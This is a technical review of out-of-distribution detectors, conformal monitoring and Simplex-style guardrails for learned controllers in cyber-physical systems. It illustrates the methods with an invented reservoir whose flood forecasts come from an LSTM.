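At one check an hour, a false alarm rate of 2 percent means about 175 false alarms a year. A run of low p-values is much stronger evidence of a change than a single one, and a martingale is a running total of this evidence. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets every hour that the next p-value will be low. If the inputs are familiar, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the stake keeps growing, the inputs have probably changed.

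One such bet multiplies the stake by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. This factor averages exactly 1 when p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are for familiar inputs.

| Hour | p-value | Factor | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 39 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5 | 195 |

If the inputs are familiar, the chance that the stake ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$, a result called Ville's inequality. An alarm set at 100 times the starting value therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs. The stake in the table reaches that level in hour 6.

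However, the stake shrinks when inputs are ordinary. After 100 ordinary hours, it would typically be about four billionths of its starting value, and it would then need 15 hours with a p-value of 0.01 to reach 100, instead of three hours. One remedy is to start a new bet every hour and add up all the stakes, since the recent ones haven't had time to shrink. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers the average time between false alarms. Prinster and colleagues set that average at 20,000 observations in their tests, which would be more than two years of hourly checks.

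### An early demonstration on camera images

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a working detector that combines these parts. It was tested on camera images from a driving simulator. In the main test, a car approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. One neural network estimated the distance from the images and another controlled the brakes. The networks had learned from images with little or no rain, at settings of 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. Heavier rain changed the images but not how the car handled. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m, compared with an average error of about half a metre in normal conditions, and the cars collided.

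The detector used an autoencoder that rebuilds each image several times with small random variations. Each reconstruction error gave a p-value, a martingale combined the p-values for that image, and a CUSUM tracked the result across images. Unfamiliar rain appeared in 92 of 200 simulations. With six different settings, the detector raised an alarm in all 92 and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was 18 to 20 frames, or just under a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 25 m.

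A second detector used a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point and scored each new image by its distance from that point. It did about as well as the autoencoder and took 2 milliseconds per image, compared with 37 for the autoencoder with ten reconstructions. With 20 reconstructions, the autoencoder took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

These results are excellent, but the only change in the main test was steadily heavier rain. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose alarm settings that gave short delays, apparently using the same 200 runs, so results on new runs would probably be somewhat worse. In another experiment, they painted lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

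### Why sequences are harder

A reservoir's inputs form a sequence, so a detector has to judge a window of readings, not just the latest one. Someone must choose how long the window is. A three-hour window is too short to show that the river hasn't responded to yesterday's rain. A 30-day window can show this, but its score barely changes when one afternoon's readings are unusual.

Successive windows also overlap. If 24-hour windows start an hour apart, each shares 23 readings with the next, so one strange reading affects 24 scores in a row. A martingale would count these as 24 separate pieces of evidence. In the betting example, three p-values of 0.01 from the same faulty reading would multiply the stake by 125, enough to cause a false alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos had this problem with video, where successive images are so similar that a martingale grows steadily even on familiar roads. Their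 second detector used only the last few images, which they assumed differed mainly by random noise.

Overlapping windows can also make a forecaster's test results misleading. Sanad and colleagues first split such windows at random into training and test sets, so most test windows had near-copies in the training set. When they held out whole programs for testing instead, the LSTM's average error rose from 0.4 to 0.9 percent.

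If the calibration examples all come from summer, every winter day looks unfamiliar, but if they come from the whole year, meltwater in July passes as normal because it is normal in April. Engineers can instead compare each day with calibration days from the same season, but 199 calibration days spread over the year would leave only about 50 per season, raising the lowest possible p-value from 0.5 percent to about 2 percent.

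### Detectors built for time series

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) designed a detector for windows of data in which each reading looks normal but the order is wrong, such as video from a frozen camera that keeps sending the same ordinary picture. They changed the timing of familiar windows at random, for instance by reversing them, shuffling them or doubling their speed, left some unchanged, and trained a network to identify the change. The network does this well on familiar windows and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a window is. A frozen video looks the same forwards and backwards, so the network cannot identify the reversal.

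CODiT repeats this with several random changes and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. For two p-values with product $t$, the combined value is $t(1 - \ln t)$, so 0.05 and 0.10 combine to 0.03. To keep the calibration examples independent, the researchers took only one window from each recording. This avoids overlapping windows but uses up data quickly, and their driving test had only 13 calibration recordings.

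In simulated driving, the detector scored 99.7 for fog and 98.9 for night, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar windows. The best earlier detectors scored 86.1 for fog and 95.6 for night. In snow, an earlier detector scored slightly higher than the new one.

Another test used walking patterns, which are closer to the sensor data of a dam or a medical device. The network learned from healthy people's strides, using filters instead of changes in timing, and the detector then had to pick out people with one of three neurological diseases. It scored 84 to 87 overall, compared with 76 for a simpler method. When the window grew from 16 to 20 readings, the score for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis rose from 69 to 81, while the scores for Parkinson's and Huntington's disease hardly changed. The best window length therefore depends on the type of abnormality,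 which is not known in advance.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to a single window. Extending it to a sequence would require fresh calibration examples for every window, which is impractical, so Kaur and colleagues reused the same ones. In their driving test, the false-alarm rate still matched the chosen level on average. Fisher's method also assumes that the p-values are independent, which is doubtful in the walking test because 100 p-values described the same window and the calibration data came from only five people.

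The most useful successor for a forecasting system is probably W1-ACAS, from IBM Research. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) applies the conformal method to a forecaster's recent errors. The p-value of the latest error is the weighted share of past errors at least as large. The software keeps adjusting the weights so that recent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in normal operation. If errors follow a cycle, past errors from the same part of the cycle come to count for more, which helps with patterns such as the daily rise and fall of electricity demand. The forecaster predicts each moment 15 times, from 1 to 15 steps ahead, and the software takes the median of the 15 p-values so that one bad forecast can't cause an alarm on its own.

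On seven datasets with known anomalies, using the foundation model Chronos as the forecaster, the detector had a false alarm rate of 7.7 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for a conformal method with fixed weights. The researchers used the known anomalies to choose the alarm threshold for both methods, so a real installation would do worse. On a measure that balances missed anomalies against false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.36 and the fixed-weight method scored 0.31.

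Martinez Gil and colleagues report that the method detects the start of an abnormal period and then quickly adjusts to it, which keeps the number of alarms down. But in a long flood, this adjustment could stop the alarm while the forecasts were still wrong.

Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, runs two martingales. One monitors the inputs alone, and the other monitors how the inputs relate to the outcomes. WATCH adapts only to changes in the inputs. If nothing else has changed, it adjusts its error margins and raises no alarm. If both martingales grow, the inputs are probably too unfamiliar to adjust to, as in a record storm. If only the second grows, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as after the wildfire.

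On three standard datasets, the method detected a harmful change after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method. With hourly data, 116 observations take almost five days, which is fast enough to notice that a fire has altered the basin but too slow to catch a flood. The proof also requires that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones, a condition the researchers added in a later correction. River flow does not meet this condition, because rain last night and rain last month have different effects today.

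### Forecasting the danger instead

An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show this with a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole upright. In those cases, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have raised needless alarms.

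*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) therefore proposes forecasting safety violations directly. Its main example is an aircraft that steers along a runway using a network's estimates from camera images. The safety limits include staying within 5 m of the centreline and pointing no more than 5° away from it. A second model receives the network's recent estimates, the aircraft's recent deviations and conditions such as cloud cover. It forecasts a range of possible deviations for the next three seconds, and the system warns if a chosen point in that range breaks the limit. The equivalent for the reservoir would be to make a pessimistic forecast of the water level and warn if that forecast passes 100 m.

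They simulated 1,996 runs and compared four forecasting models. These are the results for the best one, a transformer:

| Safety limit | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance from centreline | 99.5th percentile | nearly 100% | 92.4% |
| Heading | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |

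The method worked very well for the centreline. For the heading, where violations were much rarer, it still missed 7 percent of them at its most cautious setting, and more than two-thirds of its warnings were false. A recurrent model that feeds its own predictions back as inputs did much worse on the heading at the same setting, missing 25 percent of the violations, and 88 percent of its warnings were false.

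Sharifi and colleagues had many failures to learn from, because about half of their simulated runs left the centreline by more than 5 m. A dam has no such record, so its engineers would have to simulate the failures. The warning model is also a learned forecaster, so an unfamiliar storm could make it err in the same way as the model it is supposed to check.

Lin and colleagues add a safety margin that grows when recent forecasts of danger have been too optimistic and shrinks when they have been accurate. They tested this on simulated racing cars with faulty sensors or more traffic than in training. When a car's distance sensor lost five of its 21 beams, a plain forecast predicted 48 percent of the violations, and one with a fixed conformal margin predicted 56 percent. Their full method, which also retrains the forecaster on its worst errors, did better than both.

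The adjustable margin has a mathematical guarantee that holds however the data change. Over a long enough period, the share of forecasts that are worse than the margin allows approaches a chosen target, such as 10 percent. With Lin and colleagues' settings, this share is guaranteed to be within 2 percentage points of the target only after 10,000 forecasts, or almost 14 months of hourly forecasts at the reservoir. All of the failures could still come in the same storm.

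## When should a detector's alarm, or its silence, be believed?

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Its silence is good evidence that the input is familiar but weak evidence that the forecast is right, because models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Mathematical guarantees only partly solve these problems, because the usual ones stop holding when conditions change, and those that still hold apply to long-run averages rather than to a single event such as a storm.

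### One real alarm in ten

Suppose the detector at the invented reservoir checks the inputs every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the inputs are unfamiliar in 10 of those hours. The detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of the unfamiliar inputs and 1 percent of the familiar ones. In an average year it gives 9.5 true alarms (95 percent of 10) and 87.5 false ones (1 percent of 8,750), so only about one alarm in ten is true.

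Familiar hours outnumber unfamiliar ones by 875 to 1, so false alarms in even 1 percent of familiar hours far outnumber the real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent, roughly the share of hours that are unfamiliar. A conformal detector needs at least 999 calibration examples to work at a significance level of 0.1 percent, because its lowest possible p-value with *n* examples is 1/(*n* + 1).

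Silence is much stronger evidence that inputs are familiar. The detector is silent for about 8,663 hours a year, and on average inputs are unfamiliar for only half an hour of that time. A silent hour therefore has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 876 before the check.

Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to cut false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar hours. The table assumes that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar hours follow two bell curves of equal width, about four standard deviations apart, which gives the 95 percent and 1 percent above.

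| False alarm rate | Unfamiliar hours detected | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 9.9 | 437.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 87.5 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 6.0 | 0.9 | 87% |

Moving from 1 to 0.1 percent removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and loses only 1.4 true ones. But the lost alarms may come from the first hours of a storm, when the inputs are only slightly unusual and a warning is most useful.

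An alarm is also more likely to be real at some times than at others. Suppose all 10 unfamiliar hours fall within the 100 hours a year when a storm warning is in force. At the original rates, the detector would raise 9.5 true alarms and 0.9 false ones in those 100 hours, so about nine in ten would be real. The other 86.6 alarms would come in ordinary weather, and all would be false. The false alarm rate is probably higher in storms, because the calibration data contain few of them, but even at 10 percent about half of the alarms during storm warnings would be real.

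If every alarm opened the gates fully for an hour, the 87.5 false alarms a year would release an extra 63 million m³ of water, equal to 31.5 m of the reservoir's depth. A single alarm therefore has to trigger a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as requesting a second forecast. Even then, frequent false alarms may make operators slower to act on real ones.

### Detection delay

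A detector can avoid many false alarms by waiting for more evidence, such as a second alarm in a row, before it reports a problem. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 10,000, which would mean less than one false report a year. In practice they cluster, because successive windows share most of their readings, so waiting removes fewer of them. Waiting also delays the first report by at least an hour, and in the worst-case flood, each hour of delay in opening the gates leaves the water 36 cm higher.

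The cumulative sum described earlier has the same trade-off. If the allowance for ordinary error stays at 15 m³/s, doubling the alarm threshold makes false alarms less likely but roughly doubles most detection delays.

| Error in every forecast (m³/s) | Hours to alarm, threshold 60 | Hours to alarm, threshold 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 25 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |

The alarm responds faster to large errors than to small persistent ones, as it should. But a single hour with an error of 60 m³/s adds only 45 to the total, too little to trigger either alarm on its own.

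Measured detection delays vary widely between systems. The camera detector described earlier took just under a second to detect heavy rain, while WATCH would need five to eight days of hourly data to detect a harmful change. A delay matters only in relation to the time available, so one second is long for a car 100 m from an obstacle but negligible for a dam.

Lin and colleagues measured how many time steps before a safety violation their racing-car monitor gave a warning, up to a maximum of five. In the test with five missing sensor beams, the average was 2.9 steps with a plain forecast and 4.75 with their full method.

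### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs on which the model errs. They call the inputs that a model handles correctly its model scope. Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes, but a detector that only compares inputs with the training data would treat both alike.

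They also argue that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they doubled the brightness of photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 percent, and at four times the brightness it fell to 38 percent. Nobody can say exactly where the photographs stop resembling the training data, but anyone with the correct labels can check whether the classifier is right. To check a forecast this way, engineers would first have to decide how large an error counts as wrong.

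To test how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones, including new types of object, blurred or brightened pictures, and pictures altered to fool the classifier. With two network designs, this made 54 tests. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count the remaining errors.

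A perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in the typical test with new types of object. It missed a larger share with altered images, and rejected many of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. Six real detectors ranked differently when they were scored on finding errors instead of unfamiliar images, so a buyer who relies on published scores for unfamiliar images could choose the wrong detector.

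The figure of 7 percent probably understates the problem for a control system, because unfamiliar images made up a large share of these tests. At the reservoir they make up about one hour in 900. Suppose the year's forecasts turn out like this:

| | Acceptable forecast | Badly wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar hours | 8,710 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar hours | 2 | 8 |

The 40 errors in familiar hours might come from a blocked gauge that reports zero rain or from a wildfire that has stripped the ground. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise 10 alarms, 8 of them useful, but it would miss 40 of the 48 bad forecasts. With the imperfect detector from the start of the section, about 1 silent hour in 217 would have a bad forecast, compared with 1 in 183 over the whole year. Silence is therefore almost no help in judging whether the forecast is right. The detector may still be worth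 having, because the 8 errors it can catch could include the record flood.

Guérin and colleagues suggest fitting a detector only to training examples that the model gets right, which takes almost no extra work. Engineers usually fit it to all of the training data. The change slightly raised the share of errors that one detector caught, from 75 to 77 percent, without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

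### Detectors that rely on the model's own signals

Many detectors treat unusual internal signals in the model, or low stated confidence, as signs of an unfamiliar input, without examining the raw input itself. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this approach cannot be reliable, because a model learns only the features that its task requires. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

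In one of their tests, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a detector tried to pick out pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal signals. The detector scored 54, where guessing scores 50, because the network's signals for dogs and cats largely overlapped. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful signals improved such detectors by more than 10 points on average. However, the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those signals, and the best selection for one kind of image made detection of other kinds worse. They report that larger models, more data and ensembles don't remove the problem.

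The evidence comes from image classifiers, but the argument also applies to an LSTM. In the hypothetical unit whose input gate closes in heavy rain, a record hour of 90 mm adds the same amount to the memory as an hour of 20 mm, so a detector that uses only that memory cannot distinguish them. A range check on the raw rainfall reading would catch the record rainfall immediately.

### The case for a cautious alarm

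In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue that an alarm about an unfamiliar input can be worthwhile even if the model turns out to be right, provided that such inputs are rare and ignoring the model for a while does little harm. The team, which includes Guérin, still distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from wrong predictions but recommends monitoring for both.

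They tested three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle against fixed operating limits. The second, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, compares the image's brightness, colour saturation and two similar properties with the training data. The third compares signals inside the network with those it produces for correct detections. On 2,212 simulated images of 79 new runways, the network made an error on 20.2 percent. All figures in the table are percentages of these images.

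| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar images (OOD) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues consider them complementary because they caught mostly different ones. But they also rejected 41 percent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught errors on 8.2 percent of all images, only slightly fewer than the monitors' 9.7 percent. The network-signal monitor did clearly better than chance, but the OOD monitor was barely better.

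The OOD monitor was much more useful when the team deliberately spoiled the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 82 percent of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected them all. The network-signal monitor caught errors on only 5 percent, presumably because the noise disrupted the signals it depends on. In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly all the errors but also rejected correct results on two-thirds of the images.

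Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable because spoiled images are rare. This is a good argument for accepting alarms on truly strange inputs. At the reservoir, a perfect detector would cause only two needless interruptions a year. But the argument does not justify the same monitor's rejection of about 19 percent of correct results on ordinary images, and the team concludes that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

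### What familiar data can teach a detector

A detector's designers usually have only familiar data, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. Fang (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when familiar data are enough to learn detection, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Detection is learnable in their sense if some procedure approaches the best available rule as it receives more familiar examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

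Researchers have proved that no procedure can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from a record of familiar ones for all possible data. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be familiar or unfamiliar. For example, a reading of zero rain can come from a dry day or a blocked gauge. The best response depends on how often gauges block, which a record of working gauges doesn't show. Detection can also be unlearnable without overlap, because a finite record is compatible with many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers proved that, when there is no overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

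A gauge that measures up to 200 mm in steps of 0.2 mm has only 1,001 possible readings, but 24 hourly readings from it can combine in about 10⁷² ways. Having a finite number of possible inputs is therefore, on its own, little practical help in detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different algorithms.

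The theorem does not rule out detectors in narrower settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is learnable if familiar inputs stay within a bounded region and every unfamiliar input lies more than some minimum distance from it. The number of examples needed can then be calculated in advance. In this case, their procedure amounts to accepting any input within that distance of a training example and rejecting everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

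This fits many industrial systems, whose temperatures, pressures and levels have physical limits. Suppose familiar rain at the reservoir lies between 0 and 60 mm an hour and the minimum distance is 10 mm. Six examples, one in each 10 mm band, are enough to cover the range. Three readings have 216 combinations of bands, and 24 readings have almost five billion billion. Real data cover far fewer combinations, because readings tend to rise and fall together. Even so, a detector with a few well-chosen inputs will need much less data than one that takes in a whole day's readings.

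The minimum distance is also a strong assumption. An hour with 61 mm of rain would break the record by only 1 mm. If the forecaster starts to fail there, a detector with a 10 mm tolerance will not raise an alarm.

### Guarantees after the data shift

A conformal guarantee depends on new data being comparable to the calibration data. If engineers set an error margin that covers 90 percent of the forecaster's calibration errors, and conditions stay the same, the next error has about a 90 percent chance of falling within it. If a change in the basin doubles the typical error, the software would still report 90 percent coverage, but the margin would cover only about 59 percent of errors, assuming they follow a bell curve centred on zero.

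A harmless change in equipment can also increase the false alarm rate. If a new rain gauge raises the detector's scores by half a standard deviation, a false alarm rate of 1 percent becomes 3.4 percent, or about 300 false alarms a year.

Robust conformal prediction widens the margin to allow for a limited shift, but someone has to specify the limit beforehand. If as many as 10 percent of future errors could be larger than any in the calibration data, no margin based on that data is guaranteed to cover more than 90 percent of future errors. In the racing-car tests by Lin and colleagues, every shift was too large for the guarantee they wanted.

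The adjustable margin described earlier comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shift. After each outcome, the software applies the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\alpha_t$ is the share that the software currently uses to set the margin. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider margin. The term $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and Lin and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which pulls the long-run share of misses towards 10 percent.

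That restores the average but helps little in a short emergency. If the errors kept growing, the margin could fail 23 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ fell below zero and the margin became unlimited. The worst-case flood at the reservoir lasts six hours. A larger $\gamma$ would make the margin adjust faster, but also vary more in ordinary weather.

Lin and colleagues compared these methods in two simulations. In the first, a small car drove through a corridor 1.5 m wide. The monitor predicted the car's path for the next five steps and warned if that path came within 0.3 m of a wall. In the second, a racing car that had trained with one other car on the track met up to five. The table gives averages over ten trials for the most severe version of each problem.

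| Method | Missing beams: violations predicted | Missing beams: correct warnings | Five cars: violations predicted | Five cars: correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Robust margin | 45% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive margin with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

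The adaptive margin helped in traffic but gave more false warnings. With missing beams, it did no better than the fixed margin, and almost all of the improvement came from retraining the forecaster on its worst errors. The robust margin predicted fewer violations than the plain forecast, even though it should be more cautious. Its results varied a lot between trials.

The retrained forecaster had already learned from runs with the same fault, whereas a dam's forecaster can't learn from a record storm before the first one happens. The monitor also had access to the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, even when the car's own sensor was faulty. The closest equivalent at the reservoir would be a reliable water-level gauge independent of the forecaster's inputs.

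### Comparative tests on time series

Few studies compare detectors on time series, and the two most relevant recent ones don't test forecasting models. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on classification networks, using 13 datasets that include hand gestures, epilepsy recordings and road traffic. They trained each network on half of the classes in a dataset and used the other half as unfamiliar examples. Earlier studies had often taken these from a completely different source, such as heart signals for a network trained on brain signals, which makes detection easy.

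Most of the detection methods were unreliable, and they did clearly worse with an LSTM than with a convolutional network or a transformer. In a further test of ways to vary the training data, the best average score was 63, where guessing would score 50. Methods that modelled the network's internal features in detail did best. All of the methods relied on signals from the trained network, so the results don't show how well a detector that looks for unusual raw readings would work. Ten of the 13 datasets had fewer than 300 training recordings, so the methods might do better with an LSTM trained on decades of river data.

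Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors in a setting closer to a control system. A neural network controlled a simulated spacecraft landing under nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors accurately identified disturbed sensor readings and sudden changes of regime. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands were hard to detect. At the reservoir, the equivalents would be a river gauge that reports an hour late and a gate that opens only half as far as the controller ordered. In both cases, every individual reading would look normal.

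A detector's score can drift during a landing, so Mittag and colleagues compared each score with scores from the same moment in undisturbed landings. Without this comparison, a reservoir detector whose score rises every spring would seem to detect any fault that engineers introduced in April.

Their test covers only one task and one trained controller. They created the sensor faults by altering the recordings after the landing, so the controller never reacted to the false readings. Dam engineers could use the same method on their own records to test a detector for late gauge readings. To test whether it detects a faulty gate, they would need a simulation in which the water level responds to the fault and the controller responds to the water level.

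## How does a fixed safety limit protect against a wrong forecast?

Engineers can calculate a fixed safety limit without using a forecast. They start with a state the plant must never reach, such as a water level of 100 m, and work out how much closer the plant could get to it after the emergency response begins, in the worst conditions they plan for. They then set the limit that far short of the dangerous state. A learned controller can act freely on its forecasts until the plant reaches the limit, when a deterministic guardrail takes over. The guardrail is a hard-coded rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The drawback is that some of the plant's capacity goes unused in ordinary operation.

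### The trip level at the reservoir

In an emergency, the guardrail at the invented reservoir can only open the gates fully. Suppose the worst-case flood of 500 m³/s begins at the moment it acts. The gates take an hour to open, and the water rises 0.72 m in that time. It rises another 1.80 m over the remaining five hours of the flood, with the gates fully open. The total rise is 2.52 m, so the guardrail must start opening the gates when the water reaches 97.48 m, which engineers call the trip level.

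If full release begins $\tau$ hours after the trip, the margin in metres is

$$0.72\,\tau + 0.36\,(6-\tau) = 2.16 + 0.36\,\tau.$$

Each hour of delay before the gates start to move therefore adds 36 cm to the margin. If the guardrail first waits 30 minutes for a human decision, the margin grows to 2.70 m.

| Wait before the gates start to open | Margin | Trip level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 m | 97.48 m |
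| 30 minutes | 2.70 m | 97.30 m |
| 1 hour | 2.88 m | 97.12 m |
| 3 hours | 3.60 m | 96.40 m |

Suppose the water is at 97.00 m when the flood arrives, and the LSTM forecasts 287 m³/s for all six hours, as in the earlier example. The controller calculates that the water will peak at 99.02 m at normal release, so it keeps the gates where they are to waste the least water. Without a guardrail, the water would reach 101.32 m. With one, the water reaches the trip level after 40 minutes, the gates are fully open an hour later, and the level peaks at 99.76 m. The peak would have been the same if the forecast had been 50 m³/s or 5 m³/s, because the guardrail depends only on the level gauge.

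The margin keeps about 5 million m³ of storage empty, enough to hold what the dam normally releases in 14 hours, and the 30-minute wait adds another 360,000 m³. The calculation also holds only if the gauge works, the gates open and no flood exceeds the planned one, and none of these is guaranteed.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design for such guardrails, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

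*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list, but not add or remove items. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

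Commands are harder to check than lists. Whether 100 m³/s is the right release for tonight depends on rain that hasn't fallen yet. Sha's system therefore checks whether the plant would still be in a recoverable state after carrying out the command. It rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and gives the others "the benefit of doubt".

A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller, such as one that uses a learned forecaster, normally runs the plant. A fallback controller is simpler and well tested. A monitor decides between them, and the cycle works like this:

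1. The monitor measures the state of the plant.
2. It checks whether the fallback controller could still bring the plant to safety from that state.
3. If so, the high-performance controller's command goes to the actuators.
4. If the plant is about to leave that recoverable region, the fallback controller's command goes to them instead.
5. Once the plant is well inside the region again, the high-performance controller resumes.

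The limit therefore depends on how good the fallback is. At the reservoir, the fallback is to open the gates fully, and the recoverable region is every level up to 97.48 m. If a new motor opened the gates in half an hour, the region would extend to 97.66 m.

The limit also depends on how often the monitor checks the water level. With hourly checks, a level of 97.40 m would pass, but by the next check the water could be at 98.12 m, which is too high to recover from. The monitor therefore has to test whether the plant will still be recoverable at the next check. This lowers the limit to 97.12 m with hourly checks, but would lower it by less than 1 cm with checks every minute.

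Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle in use. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimises control across a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

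Run-time assurance is the wider family of designs in which a monitor checks an untrusted controller and either corrects its commands or switches to a fallback.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two working Simplex systems around neural networks. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated parts) separated the network, which ran on ordinary Linux, from the monitor, the fallback controller and the motor commands, so a crash or a hacked network could not reach them directly.

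The first system balanced a rod upright on a rotating arm. Its fallback was a simple controller that made corrections proportional to the errors in the angles and speeds. The researchers combined those angles and speeds into one index, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1, because a wide gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network's response drove it towards falling. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and then returned control to the network.

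The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just within that limit. The monitor also checks that a fresh command has arrived, so a late answer can trigger the fallback.

Because time was short, Nesti and colleagues tested only the current state and did not predict the next one. They considered this acceptable because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and they never saw the omission cause a failure. When they sampled the edge of the region in simulation and varied the pendulum's properties by 5 percent, the fallback recovered from every sampled state, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

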